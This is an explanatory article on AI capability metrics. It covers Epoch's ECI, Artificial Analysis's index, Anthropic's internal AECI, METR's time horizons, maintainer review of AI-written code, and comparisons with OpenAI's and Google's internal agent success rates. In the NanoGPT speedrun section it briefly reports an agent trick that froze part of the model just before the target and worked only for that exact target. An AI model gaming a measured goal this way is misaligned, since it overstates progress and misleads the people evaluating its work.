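A model with an ECI of 140 is 5.4 points below both difficulties. For WeirdML, 0.08 × (−5.4) is −0.43, which σ turns into a score of 39%. For ARC-AGI, 0.21 × (−5.4) is −1.13, which gives 24%. (Epoch's own figure is 25%, presumably because it calculated with an unrounded slope.)

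| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The weaker model should do better on WeirdML and the stronger one on ARC-AGI, even though the benchmarks are equally difficult. The slope also affects how long a benchmark stays useful. The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*. At that pace, their scores would rise from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

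A steeper test stays useful for less time but measures more precisely. Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point corresponds to two percentage points on WeirdML and about five on ARC-AGI. If a model scored five percentage points too high by luck, its estimated ECI would rise by 2.5 points if WeirdML were the only evidence, but by only about one point if ARC-AGI were. A steep test therefore counts heavily for models near its difficulty and very little for models far from it, without anyone at Epoch setting the weights.

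### The fit in the Rosetta Stone paper

Ho and colleagues started from Epoch's database of benchmark results. Epoch had produced some of the results itself, using a consistent method, and had collected the rest from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different models. The researchers dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 1,324 scores across 179 models and 38 benchmarks, or about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

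A company that reports its own results may leave out the bad ones, which would make its models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, both of which report bad results as well as good ones.

The equation has one unknown per model and two per benchmark, or 255 in all. Ho and colleagues estimated them by least squares. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted these values to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where there are few data.

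Two of the 255 values can be set arbitrarily. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because only the difference between capability and difficulty matters. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes doesn't change them either. To fix the scale, the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

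The fit was good for such a simple equation. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the equation accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average, and on those with more than 40 it accounted for 81%. However, the researchers calculated these figures from the same scores they had used to fit the equation, so the figures don't show how well it would predict a new model's results.

The paper's estimates are least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models had done well on those benchmarks, so most scores were near zero, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think this made the benchmarks look harder than they were.

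They also used the long scale to study something that no short-lived benchmark can show, namely how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model. They assumed that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training computation:

C = k·log F + b

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Across three families of Llama models, each with a consistent training method, k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This factor ranged from 1 to 50 across the individual families, so six is only a rough central estimate.

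### The present method

Epoch has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian calculation. It begins with a broad range of possible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the scores to work out which values are plausible. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values. Epoch also reports a 90% credible interval, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the method's assumptions are correct. The error bars in the original paper instead showed how far one estimate could move before the fit became 5% worse.

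The new method also has an explicit model of noise. Real scores scatter around the score that the equation predicts, which Epoch calls μ. Epoch describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. An ordinary bell curve would allow impossible scores such as 104%. Beta models were already in use for continuous scores in educational testing, and Zopluoglu (2024) explains them in a tutorial funded by the language company Duolingo. In Epoch's version, the typical size of the scatter is:

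standard deviation = 2σ_b·√(μ(1 − μ))

Each benchmark has its own noise level σ_b, which is unrelated to the function σ. Epoch's initial guess for a typical benchmark is around 0.1. The standard deviation is then 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. A five-point miss is therefore unremarkable in the middle of the range but surprising near the top, whereas least squares would weight both misses equally.

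In full, Epoch assumes that:

score ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ), with φ = (1 − 4σ_b²) / (4σ_b²)

A noise level of 0.1 gives φ = 24 and produces as much scatter as chance alone would on a 25-question test. Many benchmarks have hundreds of questions, so on those, noise that large would have to come mainly from other causes, such as differences in scaffolds or models that are unusually good at one kind of task. Epoch estimates the noise separately for each benchmark, so benchmarks with noisier scores have less influence on the index.

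The priors for capability and difficulty are deliberately vague, with every value between −50 and 50 on the raw scale equally likely. Slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors, so how much these values usually vary is estimated from all the benchmarks together. A new benchmark with only a few results is therefore unlikely to get an extreme slope. Epoch now sets the raw scale by making the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1, so the scale no longer depends on a single benchmark, WinoGrande.

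Epoch has also tightened its rule for including a model. A model now needs at least four normalised scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because scores near 0 or 1 give little information about where it stands. Epoch's FAQ still gives the older minimum of four results of any size. Epoch keeps all the scores of models that qualify, but moves any below 0.001 or above 0.999 to those limits because a beta distribution can't produce an exact 0 or 1.

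The last step converts the raw scale into the familiar one, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. The calculation produces thousands of plausible sets of values, and Epoch converts each set separately. If c is a model's raw capability in one set, s is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and g is GPT-5's, then:

ECI = 130 + 20·(c − s) / (g − s)

Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in every set, so neither has a credible interval. Every other model is measured relative to these two, so uncertainty about the anchors' capabilities shows up in the other models' intervals instead. The effect grows with distance from the anchors. If the raw gap between the anchors were 10% narrower because GPT-5 was less capable than estimated, a model at 170 would move to about 174.

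The same formula converts the older figures to ECI scores. One unit in the *Rosetta Stone* paper equals about 24 ECI points, so GPT-4's score of 1.60 would convert to an ECI of 125. Epoch's table of mathematics scores lists GPT-4 at 125.7.

### What an ECI point means

Each ECI point multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, whatever the model's starting score, so in this sense a rise from 100 to 110 equals a rise from 140 to 150. The factor depends on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so one point multiplies the odds by 1.08 and ten points multiply them by about 2.2. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the factors are 1.23 and about 8.2.

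A single ECI value is meaningful only in comparison with another, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The *Rosetta Stone* scale, for example, has its zero at WinoGrande's difficulty, which is an ECI of about 87 by the conversion above. A constant rise in ECI also does not imply a constant rise in anything else, such as the length of task a model can complete or the money it can earn.

Small differences in score between models mean little. GPT-5 at high effort beats GPT-5 at medium effort on both Mock AIME and FrontierMath, yet Epoch AI lists it slightly lower on the index, at 149.6 against 150. Scores also change when Epoch adds models or results, because it recalculates the whole index. The same list puts o3 at about 144, while Epoch AI's later page on the frontier trend puts it at 147, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. At 14 points a year, the difference equals more than two months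 of progress. Anyone studying a trend should therefore take all the scores from the same edition of the index.

A more basic objection is that the steps are equal because of the equation, not because they represent equal increases in capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares this to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The objection is correct, because one could stretch part of the ECI scale, bend the logistic curves to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The logistic curve is a sensible convention, and it affects the spacing between models much more than their ranking.

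The index also compares a model's performance with that of other large language models, as Epoch notes in *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). A benchmark's difficulty rating therefore reflects how hard it is for those models, and a test that people find trivial can have a high rating.

A single number also cannot describe a model that is strong in one subject and weak in another. Epoch AI warns that a specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160.

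### A weighted average of chosen tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a simpler design. It chooses a set of tests, runs the models on them under the same conditions and averages the results with fixed weights. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the tests in version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index.

| Category | Tests and their share of the index |
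|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Anyone can check the arithmetic behind a composite index. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. Their average is 26.05, and the published overall score is 26.0.

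The weights reflect an opinion about what matters. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, contributes 10% of the index through the share of correct answers and another 5% through a measure of how well a model avoids making things up. AA-Briefcase, a set of realistic business projects, produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, mostly from comparing the work of two models at a time. To turn the rating into a test score, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 percentage points to the test score and 0.75 points to the index. A different divisor would change how much the same gain adds. Epoch avoids this particular choice by leaving out benchmarks scored with Elo ratings.

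The fixed design has advantages for someone choosing between current models. A reader who disagrees with the weights can change them and recalculate. New releases don't alter older models' scores, because Artificial Analysis freezes each model's Elo rating when it adds the model to the index.

The average is less suitable for tracking progress over years. It treats every percentage point alike, and it saturates when its tests do, so Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that version 4.0 dropped three tests that companies often cited in their marketing. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed a fourth and changed the weights. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded one of the tests and the AI models that grade the answers, and most scores rose slightly although the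 models being graded had not improved.

Globaia had this problem with a public chart of the best model's score since 2023. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models, so the chart lacked a comparable history, and in November 2026 Globaia switched to the ECI. The new chart runs from 122 for GPT-4 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch designed its index for this situation, so old models don't have to be run on new tests as long as enough models in between have been run on both old and new ones.

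### Anthropic's private version

Anthropic applies Epoch's method to its own data to watch for sudden changes in its rate of progress. It introduced its internal index, the AECI, in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos Preview. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It counts different settings of a model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as separate models.

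The AECI and the public ECI are not comparable, even though the numbers look alike. Only a few models and tests link Anthropic's internal results to the public ones, so, as with Llama 2-7B and GPT-5, the distance between the two groups is uncertain, however well each is measured on its own. The two indices also use different mixes of benchmarks, and Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

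Private tests have some appeal because other companies can't train their models on them, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic points out that anyone can reproduce the method with public scores, but doing so gives different numbers. For Mythos Preview, the company published the index only as a chart, so AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off the image.

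Anthropic's experience also qualifies the claim that such an index is saturation-proof. Anthropic used hundreds of benchmarks but found that most were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain. A later model, Mythos 5.1, has an AECI of 161.98, with a 95% confidence interval of 158.20 to 169.00 reported by Anthropic. The interval extends almost twice as far above the estimate as below it. This asymmetry is expected when hard tests are scarce, since easy tests can rule out a low capability but not a very high one. The index has no maximum, but without new and harder benchmarks it gradually becomes less able to measure how far ahead the best model is.

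Anthropic's interval also means something different from Epoch's. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the middle 95% of the results. This shows how much the score depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included, but not what score a different collection would have given. Fable 5.2's score of 174 on the ECI is therefore no evidence that it is more capable than Mythos 5.1, which scored 162 on the AECI.

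## The case for measuring real work instead

Composite indices and time horizons both rely mainly on tasks designed to be scored by a program or an answer key. Critics argue that both therefore overstate what AI can do in practice, and would rather measure how agents perform on the actual work people give them. Some data on this is now available, because OpenAI began publishing its own agents' success rates in September 2026.

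The best argument for measuring real work is that benchmarks favor tasks that are easier for AI agents. A task that a program can score needs complete instructions, an agreed measure of success and an environment that resets after each run, all of which also help the agent. A job that depends on last month's conversation with a colleague, or on what a particular customer will tolerate, rarely gets into a test. Combining 40 benchmarks doesn't remove this bias if all their tasks were selected in the same way. Measuring tasks by how long they take people doesn't remove it either, because an hour of well-specified work counts the same as an hour of messy work.

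### Task realism

Witkin bases this case mostly on METR's own admissions, especially its messiness scores. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline result, since those tasks are the most like real software engineering, and that the chart would then never have become famous.

The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because it reflects the length of the tasks as well as their messiness, and doesn't separate the two. Among tasks of equal length, models did succeed less often on the messier ones, so Witkin is right about the direction of the effect. But the models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure can't show how large the gap between tests and real work is today.

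Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. Witkin could check 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the time-horizon paper. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that remembers a solution gets credit for an ability it may not have. This would distort the trend only if newer models remember more or less than older ones did, and a count of public tasks doesn't show whether they do.

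In the comments on the article on the news site Transformer, a reader objected that sceptics had expected the exponential trend to fail outside software, and that METR's later study of other domains was evidence against this. Witkin replied that METR's results shouldn't change anyone's mind at all.

That goes too far. METR agrees that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, but a constant overstatement would not change the growth rate. The size of the gap therefore matters, as does whether it changes as models improve, but Witkin measures neither.

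### Code that passes tests but fails review

METR measured part of the gap in its *Research Update* (2025), which tested agents from early 2025 on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents' code often did what the task required, but it was unusable as it stood because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was badly written. After spending a few hours improving their instructions, METR picked one run per task at random and judged by hand whether the project could accept the code without substantial extra work.

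A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. METR had them review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them which changes came from an AI. All but 31 of the 296 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

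Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a rate of 34%, for example, scores 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

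The comparison favored the models in some ways. For example, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because the agents hadn't been told to write any. But it also put the models at a disadvantage, because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on the models' ability, and suspects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

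The maintainers' reasons for rejection partly support this. Many changes failed only because of code quality problems, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem despite passing the tests. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality, which is progress that a maintainer's yes-or-no decision doesn't measure.

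METR also calculated time horizons under both standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when the automatic tests judged its work and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. Few of the benchmark's tasks are very short or very long, so the exact lengths are uncertain, but METR is confident that the automatic tests overstate the horizon by a lot.

### The expenditure horizon

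Maintainers' decisions don't take cost into account. An agent that produces acceptable work may still cost too much, and time horizons don't specify how much an agent may spend. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice for smaller budgets and the human for larger ones.

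METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps.

To estimate what people's progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their improvements. These took about 140 hours in total and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8%, which works out to about 14 hours per 1%. An AI model also used the code and discussions to estimate the effort behind every record. After METR scaled these estimates up to match the contributors' reports, the estimates came to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

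If G(B) is the percentage by which an agent has sped up training after spending B dollars, the expenditure horizon is the budget at which

G(B) = B / 2,500

METR started six models from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds and gave each a budget of up to $10,000 over five days for computing and its own running costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 proved to be noise when measured repeatedly, so their horizon is zero. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%.

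An agent that beats a human for $1,000 doesn't beat ten humans for $10,000. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, further spending buys little, while people keep finding others.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected trick froze part of the model just before it reached the target, and it worked only for that exact target. The acceptable gains were about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5. People would have delivered those gains for roughly $2,250 and $1,250, while the agents had budgets of up to $10,000.

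The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, as METR's own check shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The true human cost could well be above $2,500. METR left out about 500 hours that one contributor had spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted for an improvement. A higher human cost makes the agents look better. But for Opus 4.8, the speed-up at the break-even point rises only from 1.3% to 1.4% between the last two rows, because its progress has nearly stopped by then.

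The agents could also have been cheaper to run. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up encouraged wasteful ones. Cheaper experiments wouldn't have increased the total speed-up much, since the curves had already flattened, but better models might. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR tested none of the models released in the weeks before the study, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also didn't test people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them.

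The speedrun's main advantage as a test of real work is that agents compete with people who know the project well, on code those people have already worked hard to improve. But success is still measured only by time, so the results provide little evidence of how agents would do at work that consists mostly of deciding what counts as an improvement.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies can observe a much wider range of work, because their researchers use agents all day. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether tasks in its researchers' sessions had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. METR, in contrast, timed people on most of its tasks.

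OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Open-ended work is the hardest to classify as a success or failure, so the first exclusion may cause the data to underrepresent the tasks behind critics' worries about realism. Tasks in the September data could also count as successful if a human intervened, as happened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

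In an update published on November 18, OpenAI reports that the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates vary widely by kind of work. The second and fourth figures below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

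| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

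These differences make the overall trend hard to interpret. Suppose that 30% of requests are for monitoring and 70% are for code for running models. At the rates in the table, agents succeed on 41% overall. If researchers then learn what agents are good at and raise monitoring to 60% of requests, the overall rate rises to 57% with no improvement in the agents. The rate can also understate improvement when people give a better model harder jobs. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

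An agent that fails more than half the time can still be useful. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Infobae mentions another survey, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model over a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, which would pay for 16 hours of human work at the wage METR assumed for the speedrun. OpenAI doesn't pay itself list prices, so this is at best a rough indication of value, but it suggests that researchers can put up with many failed attempts.

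Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model in October. The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it does find that some parts of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

### Naam's comparison

In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam used these charts in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that the famous graphs are badly misleading about real work. By his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI.

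He compares these lengths with the 80% horizons expected from the models' ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the horizon. The inferred horizon works out to about nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's, which is 33 and 41 times their respective internal horizons. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100, though he credits it with warning that benchmark times and real times could differ a lot.

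The nine hours and six hours are themselves estimates. If the ECI-based prediction is five points too high, the gap halves.

A bigger problem is that the hours depend on who does the work. METR replies that its times fit a newcomer, not someone who knows the project. Naam accepts this and estimates that newcomers take up to ten times as long, while in METR's small trial on its own code they took 5 to 18 times as long. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates describe their own experienced staff, this difference alone could explain most of the gap.

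| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in Naam's comparison | 33-fold | 41-fold |
| Left if newcomers take 5 times as long | 7-fold | 8-fold |
| Left if newcomers take 18 times as long | 2-fold | 2-fold |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR found about a sixfold gap between automatic tests and maintainers' decisions. That would explain most of the remaining difference if newcomers take 5 times as long as insiders, and all of it if they take 18 times as long. These two known differences could therefore account for most or all of Naam's result, so METR's measurements and OpenAI's can both be right. The gap is still real for a manager deciding whether to give a job to an agent or to an experienced colleague. The manager needs to know how long the colleague would take and whether the agent's result would be usable, so Naam's 16 minutes is a better guide than nine hours.

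The comparison is also fragile because it uses 80% success. Researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and the agent's tools sometimes break. If these problems make one task in ten impossible to complete, the agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, which raises the odds of success it needs on those tasks from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. With the range of β found for METR's models, 0.6 to 1, this alone would shorten the measured 80% horizon by between a half and two thirds, but the 50% horizon by only 20 to 30%. If two tasks in ten were impossible to complete, no agent could exceed 80%.

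Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this problem, so his 16 minutes is longer than the company's own number. He finds that the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. That is plausible for a 33-fold gap, but less so for his claim about growth, because a change of a few percentage points in the share of hopeless tasks could look like progress or stagnation.

### Is the gap constant or widening?

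A constant 33-fold gap is a delay of five doublings, which takes a year and a half at the 3.6-month doubling time of METR's newest suite, or about three years at the original seven months. Naam grants that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening. His evidence is that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

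OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. In METR's formula, the log-odds of success on a task of length t equal β(log h − log t), so success rates at two task lengths determine both β and the horizon h. The calculation below uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of OpenAI's two groups, as the typical task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
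| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Steepness β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is faster than METR's original trend but slower than its newest one. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the curve became flatter. Naam could therefore be right at 80% while the gap at 50% is growing slowly or not at all.

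The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% figures. They extend the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, where this data begins. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put the March figure anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October figure anywhere from 12 to 21. A change in the mix of tasks could still have affected the 50% figures.

METR's study of maintainers avoids a changing mix of tasks because all five models attempted the same issues. Its time horizons are below, from the oldest model to the newest.

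| Model | Automatic tests | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The gap is twofold for the first model and about sixfold for the last. It peaks at about 20-fold for GPT-5, whose code the maintainers often rejected on quality. METR's 95% confidence interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, which METR considers too wide to take seriously, so these figures don't establish that the gap is widening.

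The percentages look a little more conclusive. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. But among models that were the best available at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores. *Are LLMs not getting better?* reexamines the same data and questions whether the maintainers' acceptance rates justify even METR's gently rising line, but five models are too few to settle that.

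Comparing percentage points is also flawed. Suppose maintainers are always two units of log-odds stricter than the tests. A model that improves by one unit might go from 50% to 73% on the tests and from 12% to 27% with the maintainers. The gap grows from 38 points to 46, although the difference in difficulty hasn't changed. At these scores, we should therefore expect the maintainers' pass rate to rise by fewer percentage points even if they stay equally strict relative to the tests.

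The best evidence for a constant gap is still METR's early finding that performance improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks, though even the messier tasks had automatic scoring. There is good reason to expect the gap to widen, because companies can train models directly on tasks a program can check. The models' weak results on the judgement tasks in TH2 fit that explanation, but they come from one point in time.

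Settling the question would require giving each new model the same set of real tasks. People who know the projects would need to supply the human completion times, and the same reviewers would need to grade the results blind, along with some human work to show how strict they are. The tasks would also have to range from minutes to days, because the narrow range in SWE-bench Verified made METR's trend so uncertain. OpenAI could do an easier version by rerunning its March requests with its October agents, or by publishing monthly success rates for each combination of task length and type, so that readers could hold the mix of tasks constant.

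Even then, getting an answer would take time. If horizons double every 3.6 months on benchmarks and every five months in real work, the ratio between the two grows by a factor of only 1.9 in a year, while the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon alone spans a factor of 13.

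## How the two scales are related

Naam's comparison converted ECI scores into hours. Others do the same because an index score is usually available sooner than a time horizon. The score needs only benchmark results, which companies usually publish when they release a model, whereas METR may take some time to measure a new model and skips some models entirely. Whether the conversion is sound depends on how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a person.

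### One curve, two sources of difficulty

Both methods use the same logistic curve. Written in log-odds, their formulas are:

index: log-odds of the score = α(C − D)

horizon: log-odds of success = β(log h − log t)

Here log h stands in for capability C, log t for difficulty D, and β for α.

The two scales measure a task's difficulty differently. Epoch AI's index infers it from the AIs' own scores, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* explains, while METR uses the time humans take. The resulting ratings can be far apart. When the games in ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model failed at them, so an index would have rated them extremely hard. A scale of human time would have rated them by how long people needed to finish them.

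To link the scales, suppose that difficulty for AI, measured in index points, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time:

D(t) = a + k·log₂ t

Here t is in minutes, a is the difficulty of a one-minute task, and k is the number of points that each doubling of human time adds. A model has an even chance of success when difficulty equals its capability, so its horizon h satisfies C = a + k·log₂ h. Solving for h gives:

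h = 2^((C − a)/k)

Adding x points to C multiplies the horizon h by 2^(x/k), whatever C was before. If k is 5, five points double the horizon, ten quadruple it and about 17 multiply it by ten.

The 80% horizon grows by the same factor if all models have equally steep curves, because it is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. The curves actually differ somewhat in steepness (Claude Opus 4.6 has an unusually flat one), so a rule for one horizon is only approximately right for the other.

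Index points therefore correspond to doublings of the time horizon, not to hours. METR estimates a time horizon of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. That increase of about 7 hours is larger than the entire increase from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, but it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 for the earlier progress.

If the line is not straight, the factor depends on the starting point. A model needs more capability points to double its time horizon where difficulty rises steeply with human time than where it is nearly flat.

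### Nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes

Two statisticians at Berkeley have tested the straight line on METR's own data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible function of it:

log-odds of success = A − β·f(log₂ t)

A is the ability of a particular AI, while β and f are the same for all 26 AIs. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, which can bend but never slope downwards. If METR's assumption were exactly right, the fitted f would be a straight line.

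Alexander Barry had already tried splines for METR, fitting a separate curve for each AI, but they did no better than straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate curves were the reason. A single shared curve pools the evidence from all the AIs, so a bend they have in common is easier to find.

Their second statistical model gives each task its own difficulty, which human time predicts only on average. Tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, and tasks from the same family tend to deviate from the prediction in the same direction. The model also accounts for the similarity of an AI's repeated runs on the same task. If those runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. Another run on the same task therefore adds less information than METR's formula assumes, and the model gives it less weight.

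Both versions of f are close to straight over most of the range, but they are nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take two minutes. An AI therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as the same tenfold rise on METR's chart.

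The table uses made-up numbers to illustrate the size of the effect. It assumes that each doubling of human time requires five more points of capability, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where each doubling requires only one.

| Tenfold rise in horizon | Points needed if the line is straight | Points needed with the flat stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds to 2 minutes | 17 | 17 |
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 17 | 3 |
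| 10 minutes to 100 minutes | 17 | 10 |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 17 | 17 |

In this example, a five-point gain raises one model's horizon from 2 minutes to 35 minutes and another's from 30 minutes to only an hour. A chart of horizons would show a much larger proportional increase for the first model.

Nguyen and Fithian don't establish why the stretch is flat. The tasks in it may differ in difficulty for reasons that human time doesn't capture. One such reason may be the time people spent reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer, which was a large part of the total on METR's shorter tasks. This time probably has little to do with how hard a task is for an AI, so it could hide much of the relationship in this range. That is a guess, but timing only the work itself could test it.

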